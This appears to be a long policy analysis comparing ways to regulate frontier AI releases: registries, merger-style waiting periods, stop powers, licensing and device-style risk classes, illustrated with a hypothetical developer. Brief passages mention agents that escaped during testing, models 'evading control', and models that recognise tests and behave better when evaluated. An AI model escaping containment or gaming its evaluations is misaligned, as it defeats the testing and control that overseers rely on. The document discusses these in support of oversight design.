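Many generative AI services do complete China's filing process, so the market is hardly closed. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) counts 748 completed filings by the end of 2025. Ten months later the total was 1,245, an increase of about 50 a month, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of November 20.

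Another 955 services had registered through a simpler process by then. A company whose product calls a model that has already completed filing can register with its local internet office instead, and under the Guangzhou guide it doesn't need to submit a security assessment report. Tech Jack Solutions estimates that this takes two to three months. It makes sense not to examine the same model again for every app built on it. But the simpler process also favors companies that already have a model on the list, because a startup can reach the market sooner by building on one of their models than by filing its own.

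China also has a version of the customer check in practice. Each app must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number, so users and business partners can compare them with the published list.

### Keeping a register from becoming a license

Chinese officials turned filing into approval without a new statute. Developers could not launch without a number that only officials could issue, and officials could keep asking for changes before issuing it. To keep a register from becoming an approval system, a drafter has to remove both powers.

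The statute should list everything that a register entry must contain, and let the agency decide the format but not add items. The list can include the results of tests that the developer has already run, but it should not include access to the model. Once officials can test a model before listing it, they will be under pressure to refuse the ones they don't like. An authority that needs access for testing should have a separate power to demand it, and registration should go ahead in the meantime.

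An online portal could check that every field has an answer and issue the registration number at once, so that a complete filing takes effect on arrival. Officials could still investigate false answers and penalize them later. If legislators want a person to check each filing, the law should set a short deadline, perhaps five working days, after which the entry takes effect automatically. Officials should also have to request all missing information at once, since otherwise each new question could restart the deadline.

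The agency should give any refusal in writing and name the missing item, so that the developer can supply it or ask a court to decide whether the law requires it. "Not yet satisfactory" would not be a valid reason. The agency should also publish the number of refusals and the age of every pending application, which would show the kind of delay that China's figures omit.

The same limits should apply to suspension. Officials should be able to suspend an entry for a missed renewal, an unpaid fee or false information, but only after a warning and time to correct the problem. This is especially important if customers may use only registered models, because a suspension would then cut off a developer's whole business, possibly over a late form. If a model is dangerous, officials should have to use a stop power and meet whatever standard of evidence the legislature has set for it.

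## Adding a waiting period, as in merger control

Officials can stop a dangerous model before release only if they hear about it in time. Under a register or a plain notification duty, Alder, the imaginary challenger, could file in the morning and release its model that afternoon, before anyone had read the filing. A waiting period prevents this by barring release for a fixed time after filing.

American merger control works this way, and Congress adopted it to solve a similar problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department both enforce the antitrust laws against mergers. Before 1976, according to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*, companies often completed questionable deals before either agency could examine them. Consumers were harmed while the cases were in court, and even when the government won, judges were often unwilling to break up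 a company that had already merged. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 therefore requires companies to report large deals and wait before closing them.

### From filing to court

The buyer and the seller each file forms with data about their businesses and industry. Under the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026), a deal generally needs a filing only if it is worth more than $133.9 million. The fee rises with deal size, from $35,000 for deals below $189.6 million to $2.46 million for deals of $5.869 billion or more.

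A complete filing starts a 30-day wait, or 15 days for cash tender offers and bankruptcy sales. If the deal needs closer review, the two agencies agree on which of them will investigate, so the companies work with only one. Companies that close early face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day.

The agencies can end the wait early if they see no problem, but they don't have to. In fiscal 2016 they granted 1,102 of 1,374 requests for early termination. From 2022 to 2024 they granted eight of nearly 3,000, so almost every deal took the full 30 days, even if it was harmless. In 2025 they granted 265 of 911.

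If officials still have questions near the end of the 30 days, they can send a "second request" for more documents and data. The FTC says the companies may not close the deal until they have substantially complied and then waited again, usually another 30 days. Under the U.S. Code, only a court can extend this second wait without the companies' agreement. A company that finds the request unduly burdensome can petition a senior official who is not directly responsible for the case.

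Second requests are rare. Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025, and the agencies issued second requests for 41 of them, or 2.1% of the 1,944 deals that were eligible for one. But these investigations are slow, because the waiting period pauses while the companies gather their documents. Akin's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's study of publicly disclosed cases, reports an average of 9.1 months for investigations that ended in the first half of 2026, down from more than 12 months in 2025. The 2026 figure is based on only 16 cases, and Akin seems to count from when the companies announce or sign the deal, which is before they file.

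When the second wait ends, the companies may close the deal unless a court has ordered them not to. An agency that objects has to ask a federal judge for a preliminary injunction, and it can lose. After the FTC sued in August 2025, a judge blocked Edwards Lifesciences from buying JenaValve, its only rival with a clinical trial under way for a certain heart device. Another judge ruled against the FTC when it tried to stop the purchase of Surmodics, a maker of medical device coatings. The end of the wait does not count as approval, and the agencies can still challenge a deal later, even if they did not object at the time.

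### The same steps for a model

Each step has a counterpart in the release of a frontier model:

| Merger control | Model release |
|---|---|
| Buyer and seller file forms and pay a fee | Developer files its test results, safeguards and release plan, and gives reviewers access to the model |
| One agency takes the case | One office handles the developer's filing and collects questions from the others |
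| 30-day wait | Developer may keep testing and improving the model but may not release it |
| Early termination | Reviewers who have no concerns let the release go ahead |
| Second request | Reviewers ask for specific further tests, and the clock stops until they have the results |
| Agency asks a court for an injunction | Authority asks a court to block the release, or uses its own stop power |

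Alder finishes training on July 1 and wants to launch on September 1. If it tests the model in July and files on August 1, the 30-day wait ends on August 31 and doesn't delay the launch. If the reviewers send a second request on the last day and Alder answers it on September 20, the second wait ends on October 20, seven weeks after the planned launch.

The case for a waiting period is strongest for published weights, because they are even harder to recall than a merger is to undo. For a hosted model, the case rests on the damage the model could do in its first weeks.

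Far more than 2.1% of frontier models would probably receive a second request, because most reported mergers are routine, whereas a compute threshold selects the most capable models. The biggest deals are a better comparison. Of the 19 worth more than $10 billion in fiscal 2025, the agencies investigated ten and sent second requests for four. At that rate, a developer planning a launch would have to allow for the possibility of the longer review.

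Merger law also gives the judge a test to apply, which is whether the deal may substantially lessen competition. A reporting law for AI contains no such test, so a judge would have no ground for an injunction. Congress would have to add a test, such as the duty of care in the Senate draft, or give an agency the power to order a stop under a separate standard.

Agencies can also expand a review by lengthening the form. The merger agencies introduced a more demanding form in February 2025, arguing that the old one, nearly 50 years old, gave them too little information about modern deals. A federal court in Texas struck down the new form a year later. The agencies have appealed, but they accept filings on the old form in the meantime. This shows one advantage of a notification law over the Chinese filing system, where companies had no comparable way to resist new demands.

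### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026 that adopts merger control's 30-day period but does not require developers to wait. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs several agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model they are building qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners" who will receive it early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

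The government may have access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to those partners. The public release comes later. If Alder wanted its partners to have the model on August 15, officials could start testing it on July 16 without delaying the public launch on September 1.

All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A developer can therefore release a model on day ten, or never submit it. The government can ask for at most 30 days, and the developer faces no consequence if officials need longer.

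A draft that Trump declined to sign on May 21 allowed up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR. With a 90-day period, Alder would have had to hand over its model on May 17, six weeks before it finished training, or keep its partners waiting until September 29. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes the draft's review as mandatory, but BGR compared the two versions and found a voluntary window in both. BGR's account is more detailed and probably more reliable.

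The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the arrangement could miss a dangerous model: a major developer may decline to take part, officials may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the problem. The order also relies on existing budgets. It may still help defenders by giving them a chance to find and patch weaknesses in their own systems before attackers can use the same model.

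### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published the day Trump signed the order, proposes compulsory evaluation. It asks Congress to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates frontier models. Once CAISI has the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI would examine what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains. Updated versions would need a new evaluation only if they exceeded a set threshold.

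CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would decide, then publish the findings and its response to them. The blueprint leaves Congress to set CAISI's deadline. If CAISI missed it for lack of staff, hardware or time, the developer could deploy "without penalty".

A merger agency that finds a problem can go to court, whereas CAISI would have to rely on the developer to publish and act on its findings. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an annotated critique that the Institute for Security and Technology published under the blueprint's own title, compares this arrangement to a well-funded government red team attached to a disclosure requirement. A bad evaluation result might scare off customers and help a plaintiff in a later lawsuit. Khan thinks relying on disclosure and lawsuits is workable for most of the framework but not for catastrophic risks,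 since neither would undo a catastrophe.

OpenAI says the rules should not lock today's industry structure into law. Khan replies that nothing in the design ensures this, and that the evaluation and annual audit would act as a "tollbooth" for a startup when it reached the frontier. The burden would depend on the threshold and on who pays, and the blueprint does not settle either.

### If the evaluator runs out of time

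Any waiting period needs a rule for what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Merger law and OpenAI's blueprint both let the company go ahead. This especially protects challengers such as Alder. An incumbent can keep selling its older models while a new one is in review, but Alder has nothing else to sell, and each month of delay uses up money it can't replace. If a missed deadline meant refusal, an agency could keep Alder out of the market without explaining why.

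Khan objects that OpenAI's rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". Suppose CAISI can run two evaluations at a time, each takes 20 days, and the law allows 30. Five developers submit models on the same day, which could easily happen because companies rush to match each other's releases. CAISI finishes two evaluations on day 20, two more on day 40 and the last on day 60. Under OpenAI's rule, three of the five developers could launch on day 30 with no completed evaluation.

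If silence counted as refusal, CAISI would evaluate all five models, but the last developer would wait 60 days, twice the statutory period, only because others had submitted at the same time. Khan suggests a compromise in which a missed deadline triggers a time-limited extension. With one 30-day extension, CAISI could finish all five evaluations, and every developer would know from the start that the wait would not exceed 60 days.

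An extension helps with a temporary rush but not with a permanent shortage of capacity. If developers in the example kept submitting four models every 30 days, when CAISI can evaluate only three, the backlog would grow by one model a month and CAISI would soon miss the extended deadlines too. Khan also suggests matching CAISI's funding to the number of evaluations it has to do. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year. Khan expects the main costs to be experts whom AI companies also want to hire, and classified computing facilities, since running the tests is fairly cheap. Fees that rise with the size of the developer, as merger fees rise with the size of the deal, could pay for some of this without charging challengers much.

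CAISI could also make better use of the first 30 days by screening all five models in the first few days instead of taking them in the order they arrive. It could then fully evaluate the two or three that look most dangerous and let the others proceed. Merger officials do much the same when they pick 41 deals out of about 2,000 for closer review. A staff shortage would then mostly affect the models that worried CAISI least, provided the quick screening was reliable.

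The default also changes how each side behaves. When silence means permission, a developer gains if the review goes slowly, so it might delay giving reviewers access or answering their questions. Merger law deals with this by starting the clock only when the filing is complete and stopping it after a second request, but stopping the clock lets a 30-day wait grow to nine months. The agency has little reason to hurry if silence means refusal, because the public will blame it for a disaster but will rarely notice a product that arrived late.

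A good default for frontier models would probably combine these ideas. The clock would start once reviewers had a complete filing and working access to the model, and would stop only for delays the developer had caused. The authority could extend the wait once, for up to 30 days, if it explained in writing what it still needed to test. It would have to publish how often it did so, so that Congress could see whether the authority was short of staff. During the extension, the developer could release the model to a limited group of customers, much like the trusted partners in the executive order. When the extension ended, the developer could launch the model even if the authority was still finishing its evaluation.

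Models with published weights may need a stricter rule, because the weights cannot be recalled if an alarming finding emerges after release. A legislature could reasonably allow a second extension before weights are published, though the delay would hurt challengers that compete by giving their models away. Requiring the authority to persuade a judge that it needs the extra time would limit that harm, and under merger law, disputes about further time already go to a court.

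### The power to stop a release

A waiting period helps only if the authority can act on what it finds. Registration under the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would leave developers free to proceed, but section 8 contains the most detailed power to stop them so far proposed in Congress. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could be total or limited to certain users, purposes or means of access. For instance, the Secretary could let a model stay on sale but require the developer to switch off the feature that causes the danger.

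The Secretary would first issue a provisional order, which would require only a preliminary determination. Before the order, the developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, unless the danger was too imminent. The order would expire after at most 45 days, and the Secretary could not issue another on the same facts. To continue the restrictions, the Secretary would have to make a full written finding and issue a final order, which would last 90 days. Each renewal would last up to 90 days and require a new finding based on the facts at that time.

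Suppose Alder receives a provisional order on September 5. It has until September 15 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold the hearing and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. If Alder loses on October 15 and the Secretary issues a final order the same day, that order lasts until January 13. Alder can at any time ask the Secretary to lift the restrictions, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

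The burden of proof protects Alder less than it seems to, because the Secretary issues the order, chooses the hearing officer and decides the result, and the bill doesn't define "adequate". Alder cannot go to court until there is a final order, except on constitutional grounds. By then the burden has effectively moved to Alder, because the judge may set the order aside only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful. A merger agency, by contrast, has to convince a judge before it can block a deal. Speed is a good reason to reverse that sequence for AI, since a model could do serious harm while lawyers prepared their briefs, but it is less clear why a judge should have no say for up to 45 days. If a developer could ask a court to review a provisional order within a week or so, with the order in force in the meantime, the department could still act quickly and would be subject to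 an outside check.

The standard for issuing an order may also be looser than its name suggests. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out an attack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control. "Imminent" means only that this risk is "present or impending". On a literal reading, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon presents such a risk as soon as it exists, even if nobody is trying to use it that way. If Congress wants to reserve these orders for emergencies, it should say how soon or how likely the harm must be.

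Section 8 would limit the government as well as developers. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to one model with advanced hacking abilities, the Congressional Research Service noted in July. Under the bill, an order issued outside the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. Violating a valid order would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and willful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

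The bill is weak because it imposes no waiting period. According to Rep. Trahan's office, a developer must publish a transparency report "before or when deploying" a model, so Commerce might first read about Alder's model on launch day. Independent verifiers would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours if they found an imminent catastrophic risk, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists many other duties for the official whom the Secretary consults, including writing rules, licensing the verifiers and reviewing incident reports.

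OpenAI's blueprint has the opposite gap, giving officials time to examine a model but no power to stop it. A law that provided both, through a 30-day wait, one extension and Section 8 orders, would come close to the merger system.

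## Requiring approval before training or release

A license, unlike a waiting period, requires the authority's approval. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for frontier AI, would base that approval on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. Requiring approval gives officials so much power over who can enter the market that the statute has to constrain them as carefully as it constrains developers.

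### What the statute has to settle

The statute must specify whether developers need a license to train a model, to release it, or both. It must also specify which updates need a new license, for instance only those that raise the model's score on tests of dangerous capabilities by a set margin.

Applicants need to know what evidence to supply and who must produce it. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) proposes evaluations at regular intervals during training, before release, and continuously afterwards. If the law requires an outside evaluator, it should specify who pays and what happens when every qualified evaluator is busy.

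Under licensing, the developer bears the burden of proof, even when the evidence is unclear. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe in every use, so the standard should be one a developer can meet, such as showing that the model gives a novice no significant help beyond existing sources. Without a published standard, developers have to guess. The Cato Institute made this complaint about the restrictions the US government imposed in 2026 without a licensing statute.

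The authority can also approve a model with conditions. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four outcomes. If the assessment found no severe risk, the model would need no special restrictions. If it was inconclusive, the developer would monitor the model closely and limit who received its weights, perhaps for 12 months. A model with some dangerous uses could be sold with safeguards such as identity checks on customers. The developer would withhold a model only if it could not reduce the severe risks with enough confidence.

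Conditions would let Alder start earning revenue sooner, but someone has to enforce them after approval. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of drugs that the Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008. Five years after approval, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out follow-up studies.

When a license expires, the developer must prove its case again, whereas the authority must make the case for revoking a permanent one. Regular renewal suits a company's license because its staff and security change, but for a released model it makes more sense to reopen the license when new evidence appears. A license should stay valid while a renewal application is pending, since otherwise a slow official could shut down a working business. Revocation is a severe sanction, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that European supervisors can impose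 it on banks. It would end Alder's business too, but would achieve little if the model's weights were already public.

An appeal helps Alder only if it is quick. If a court overturns a refusal after a year, Alder wins permission to sell an outdated model. The statute should require written reasons for every refusal and set a deadline for the court. It should also let the court grant the license when the authority has no valid ground left to refuse, instead of sending the case back to the authority.

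### Licensing the developer, the training run or the release

A legislature can license the company, a particular training run, the release of a finished model, or some combination. These licenses prevent different things:

| License | What the authority can examine | What only this license can prevent | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Security, staff, testing procedures and past conduct | An unfit company working on any frontier model | Dangers specific to one model |
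| Training run | Size of the run, security where it takes place, plans for testing | The creation of a model under unsafe conditions | Capabilities that appear only later |
| Release | Test results and safeguards for the finished model | Public access to a model that has failed its tests | Theft and accidents before release |

A developer license is most useful against a company with a bad record. If a developer had falsified test results, the authority could bar it from starting another model, however good its next application looked. But a company with excellent procedures can still produce a dangerous model.

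A training license applies before a model exists that could be stolen. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that developers might have to show adequate protection against theft and assess risks before training begins. They compare this with experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, and with the American rules for laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped during in-house testing, so a release license would have come too late to stop them. A training license could have required stronger containment, though someone would still have had to check that it worked.

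Only a release license lets officials judge a model by its test results. Smith suggests that it could also carry retroactive requirements about how the developer trained the model, which would avoid a second application. This saves the authority work but is risky for Alder. If officials decide in August that Alder's security was inadequate in March, the company cannot go back and fix it, and has already spent most of its $200 million. A legislature that chooses this design should publish the training requirements well in advance.

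Smith also describes a separate license for data centers. In Smith's example, Microsoft would get its computing facilities approved, and OpenAI would get a license to train a model in one of them and later apply to release the model. Separate licensing could help challengers that rent chips, because they could rely on the data center's license instead of proving its physical security themselves.

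### The proposals of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. In 2023 they worried that it could burden developers out of proportion to the risks of the models then available. They wanted governments to invest in safety standards, test methods and expert staff before introducing it. They also accepted that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies to limit compliance costs for smaller organizations.

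The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published that year was broader and much shorter. It covered companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body, and their licenses would depend on maintaining programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow strong conflict-of-interest rules.

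The framework appears mainly to license developers. A company would need a testing program, but each model would not have to pass a test before release. The framework also does not specify who would bear the burden of proof or how appeals and renewals would work. These omissions are understandable in a one-page outline but would matter a great deal in a bill.

### The 2025 Hawley-Blumenthal bill

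Hawley and Blumenthal took a different approach two years later. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), or S. 2938, would create a Department of Energy testing program for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials that could include code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and deployment would include publishing an open-source model. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum.

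Although the bill bans developers from deploying a system without complying, it does not create a true license. The department would test the system and give the developer a formal report on its risks, but no official would decide whether the system was safe enough, and the bill sets no pass mark. If Alder took part in the testing and supplied everything the department asked for, it could apparently release a model that had done badly.

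Officials could still delay Alder considerably. The bill doesn't define participation, set a deadline for testing or provide an appeal. If the department kept asking for more material, Alder could not launch without risking a violation until it had answered. Chinese officials turned a filing requirement into an approval requirement in much the same way. The bill also gives the department 90 days to set up the program but doesn't delay the ban, so developers might be unable to comply at first.

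A licensing system could follow the tests. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to send Congress a plan recommending standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. The Secretary could propose a new definition of covered systems, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. It is sensible to test before designing the license, though a year may be too short to learn much. Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists two cosponsors and no action since the bill went to committee on the day Hawley introduced it.

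### Anthropic's framework and the aviation comparison

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for regulation modeled on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration. He argues that frontier models should undergo mandatory testing by a qualified third party, and that the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed." The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three risks. A government agency or government-supervised private evaluators could carry them out.

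The more detailed Advanced AI Framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is milder. It covers a developer only if it builds models that take more than 10^25 operations to train and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Alder's model is well above the compute threshold, but Alder has no revenue and a total budget of $200 million, so the framework would not apply to it. S. 2938 has no financial test, so it would apply to Alder.

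A covered developer would test its own models for the four risks, publish the results when it released a significantly more capable model, and issue a risk report at least every six months. It would also regularly engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would get access to the developer's most capable models and the unredacted reports, then publish a review. The framework does not require the evaluator to finish before a release.

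A government agency, which Anthropic leaves unnamed, would review these documents. It could act on any of four violations:

- the developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result
- the evaluator had too little time or access
- the developer's assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with safeguards in place

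Remedies would include fines, a ban on deploying further models until the developer corrects the violation, and in extreme cases limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, Anthropic suggests that the agency could be required to seek every remedy in court, with temporary orders for imminent catastrophic risks. It could also be barred from acting on its own assessment of risk, which would leave the evaluator largely to decide whether a model was too dangerous. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

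Khan calls this a "sharply different answer" from OpenAI's evaluator, which could not block a release. The remedies do differ sharply, but Anthropic presents them as options and says policymakers could begin with a lighter version. The result is closer to a stop power than to a license. A July House bill has a more direct stop power. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). To turn Anthropic's framework into aviation-style approval, a legislature would have to make each release wait for a satisfactory evaluation.

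| Proposal | Who is covered | What needs permission | Who judges safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Developers of frontier models, with the exact definition left open | Wide deployment, and possibly development | A licensing authority applying set standards |
| Hawley-Blumenthal framework (2023) | Developers of advanced general-purpose models and models for high-risk uses | Not specified, but companies need a license | An independent oversight body |
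| S. 2938 (2025) | Developers of systems above 10^26 operations | Nothing, but deployment requires taking part in testing | The Energy Department reports on risks but does not approve or refuse |
| Anthropic (2026) | Developers above 10^25 operations and a revenue or spending threshold | Nothing, unless a violation leads to a ban | Mainly independent evaluators |

### How approval produces evidence

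The best argument for a true license is that it makes developers test more. Under approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, a firm must run tests, and the regulator uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator probably demands stronger evidence of safety than the firm would demand of itself, so the firm has to run tests it would otherwise skip.

Suppose Alder is 80% sure that its model is safe and would launch it, but the authority requires 95%. A further test always clears a safe model and catches a dangerous one half the time. After the model passes one such test, the probability that it is safe rises to 89%. A second pass raises it to 94%, and a third to 97%. Alder would run none of these tests if the decision were its own, but it needs all three to get a license. Carpenter and Ezell note that most of the cost of approval comes from this testing rather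 than from the agency's decision.

A company that expects to apply again also has a reason to behave well. Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable one depends on future approvals and wants a good reputation with the regulator. The same probably holds for AI companies that replace their models every few months. Fines create a weaker incentive. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that large technology companies often budget for fines, which no company can do for a refusal to let it sell.

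### Where the drug comparison breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell do not conclude that governments should license frontier models now. A drug regulator examines a fixed molecule, and decades of research have shown how to measure dangers such as liver damage. An AI model can change after approval, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. The company that deploys a model also may not be the one that built it.

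The tests are also less reliable. Testers look for failures they can imagine, and Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during testing than in use. If a dangerous model passed each of Alder's tests nine times in ten instead of half the time, Alder would need 15 passes to reach 95%. If the model could recognize every test and always passed, the authority would learn nothing from the results, however many tests it required for a license.

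Regulators must also be able to see what companies are doing. Carpenter and Ezell cite figures showing that American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. A licensing authority for a handful of AI developers would need far fewer examiners, but it would have to start from almost nothing in building the kind of routine access that bank supervisors already have.

Drug approval developed gradually. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let federal officials remove dangerous drugs from sale but not block them before release. Review before marketing came in the 1930s, and the requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could similarly learn what to measure from lighter AI rules. They also recognize that waiting is dangerous, since the worst AI risks could cause damage that is hard to reverse before regulators have learned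 this.

### Whether anyone can enforce a license

A malicious developer can train a model without applying for a license. *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) argues that governments would have to monitor data centers to catch such developers, and that this would become harder as training became cheaper. The cost of training an image classifier to a given performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Falcon, one of the most capable open-source language models at the time of the paper, was trained on 384 chips over 60 days, at an estimated cost of less than $1 million.

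Frontier training is much easier to notice. Falcon used about 553,000 chip-hours. Alder's run uses 30,000 chips, each more powerful than Falcon's, for 122 days, or about 88 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that costs $176 million. Few data centers can host such a run, and their owners would know about it, so a government could probably enforce a training license against the first companies within its territory to reach a new capability. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a high compute threshold might make licensing more feasible, but they expect the benefit to last a few years at most.

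The length of the delay depends on how fast costs fall. A 44-fold fall in seven years means costs halve about every 15 months. At that rate, Alder's $176 million run would cost $1 million after nine or ten years. If costs instead fell by two-thirds each year, it would take less than five years.

But copying a model can be much quicker than waiting for training to become cheap. Anderljung and colleagues report that users posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online within a week of its restricted release in 2023. Stanford researchers then used another model's outputs to imitate ChatGPT for less than $600, though later work found that this method did not match the original's capabilities. Other developers may also catch up independently. DeepMind had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, while an open reproduction of the protein-folding model AlphaFold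 2 took about two years.

The lag between leading models and those with published weights therefore limits the benefit of a national license. Suppose the lag is six months and the authority refuses to let Alder sell a model with dangerous hacking skills. Six months later, anyone may be able to download a similar model from a developer in a country without licensing. The refusal would still give software companies six months to find and fix security flaws in their products, which could be very valuable. A similar delay would help less against biological weapons because the most important protective measures take years to build, as Anthropic's framework notes.

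Kapoor and Narayanan also warn that licensing would leave the most advanced models to a handful of companies. Licensing could have this effect even if some developers can evade it, because Alder is unlikely to do so. It needs investors, a cloud provider and business customers, all of whom will expect it to obey the law. Concentration also creates risks, since thousands of apps could share one model's security flaws, and a job applicant could be rejected everywhere because employers use the same screening model.

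A training run costs $176 million, so few companies can compete even without a license requirement. Licensing would make it harder still for marginal firms such as Alder, whose expected profit is only $25 million. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that approval regulation may work partly because there are few firms to watch, so a licensing authority could find a concentrated market convenient.

A statute can limit the damage by taking account of what is already available. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a capability should count as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk of harm. If Alder can show that its model is no more dangerous than one anyone can download, refusing it a license would protect almost nobody and remove a competitor. The authority should have to approve such a model promptly, even if it would have refused the same model a year earlier.

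## Sorting models into risk classes, as medical devices are

A single licensing rule puts a newcomer's modest model through the same review as the most dangerous model yet built. American law avoids this problem for medical devices by sorting them into risk classes. A company can sell a new tongue depressor without any review, while a new pacemaker needs approval based on clinical evidence.

### The three device classes

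The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has defined about 1,700 generic types of device and assigned each to one of three classes, according to the FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device*. Devices in every class must meet the "general controls", the law's baseline requirements.

Class I devices carry the lowest risk. Usually only general controls apply to them, and about 74% of Class I types are exempt from filing anything before sale. Class II devices carry moderate risk and must also meet "special controls", such as a performance standard for that type of device. Most of their makers file a 510(k) to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the "predicate"). Class III devices carry the highest risk and generally require premarket approval (PMA), for which the company must supply its own clinical evidence.

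A 510(k) is officially called a "premarket notification", but in practice it is a form of prior approval with an easier test, because the maker can't sell the device until the FDA agrees that it is equivalent to a legally marketed one.

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) reports that only about 2% of the FDA's product codes are in Class III, which has the hardest route to market, while about 41% are in Class I and 56% in Class II.

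### Fees and waiting times

The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* lists the fees for October 2026 to September 2027. The goals and average times below come from the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* and its *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026). The table includes the De Novo route, for new types of device with low or moderate risk.

| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Goal for the FDA's own review | Average total time |
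|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 95% within 90 days | 139 days (filed in fiscal 2024) |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 90% within 150 days | 219 days (fiscal 2024, based on roughly the first 60% of cases to close) |
| PMA | $636,732 | $159,183 | 90% within 180 days, or 320 if an advisory committee meets | 302 days (fiscal 2023) |

The FDA nearly always meets its review-time goals, but companies wait much longer for a decision because the clock stops while they answer the agency's questions. For premarket approval (PMA) applications filed in fiscal 2024 that did not go to an advisory committee, the FDA had met its 180-day goal in 61 of the 62 cases decided by March 2026. The average case took 316 days, including 146 days when the FDA was waiting for the company. A legislature that sets a deadline for AI reviews should therefore require the authority to publish the total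 time to a decision as well as its own review time.

Recent approvals have taken longer still. Among devices that the FDA authorized in the first half of 2026, PMAs took an average of 599 days and 510(k)s took 156, according to an analysis by the investment firm BTIG (MedTech Dive, 2026). A few very slow cases raised the PMA average, which covers only 23 devices.

Small companies pay a quarter of the standard fee for each of these routes. Lachman Consultants' *FY 2026 MDUFA Fees* (2025) puts the limit for this discount at $100 million in annual receipts, and companies below $30 million may pay nothing for their first premarket application. But the fee is a small part of the cost. Rogers cites a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies that put the average cost of FDA-related work at $24 million for a 510(k) and $75 million for a PMA. The PMA discount saves about $478,000, or 0.6% of that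 $75 million. Alder, the imaginary challenger, would similarly gain little from a cheap application if the tests remained expensive.

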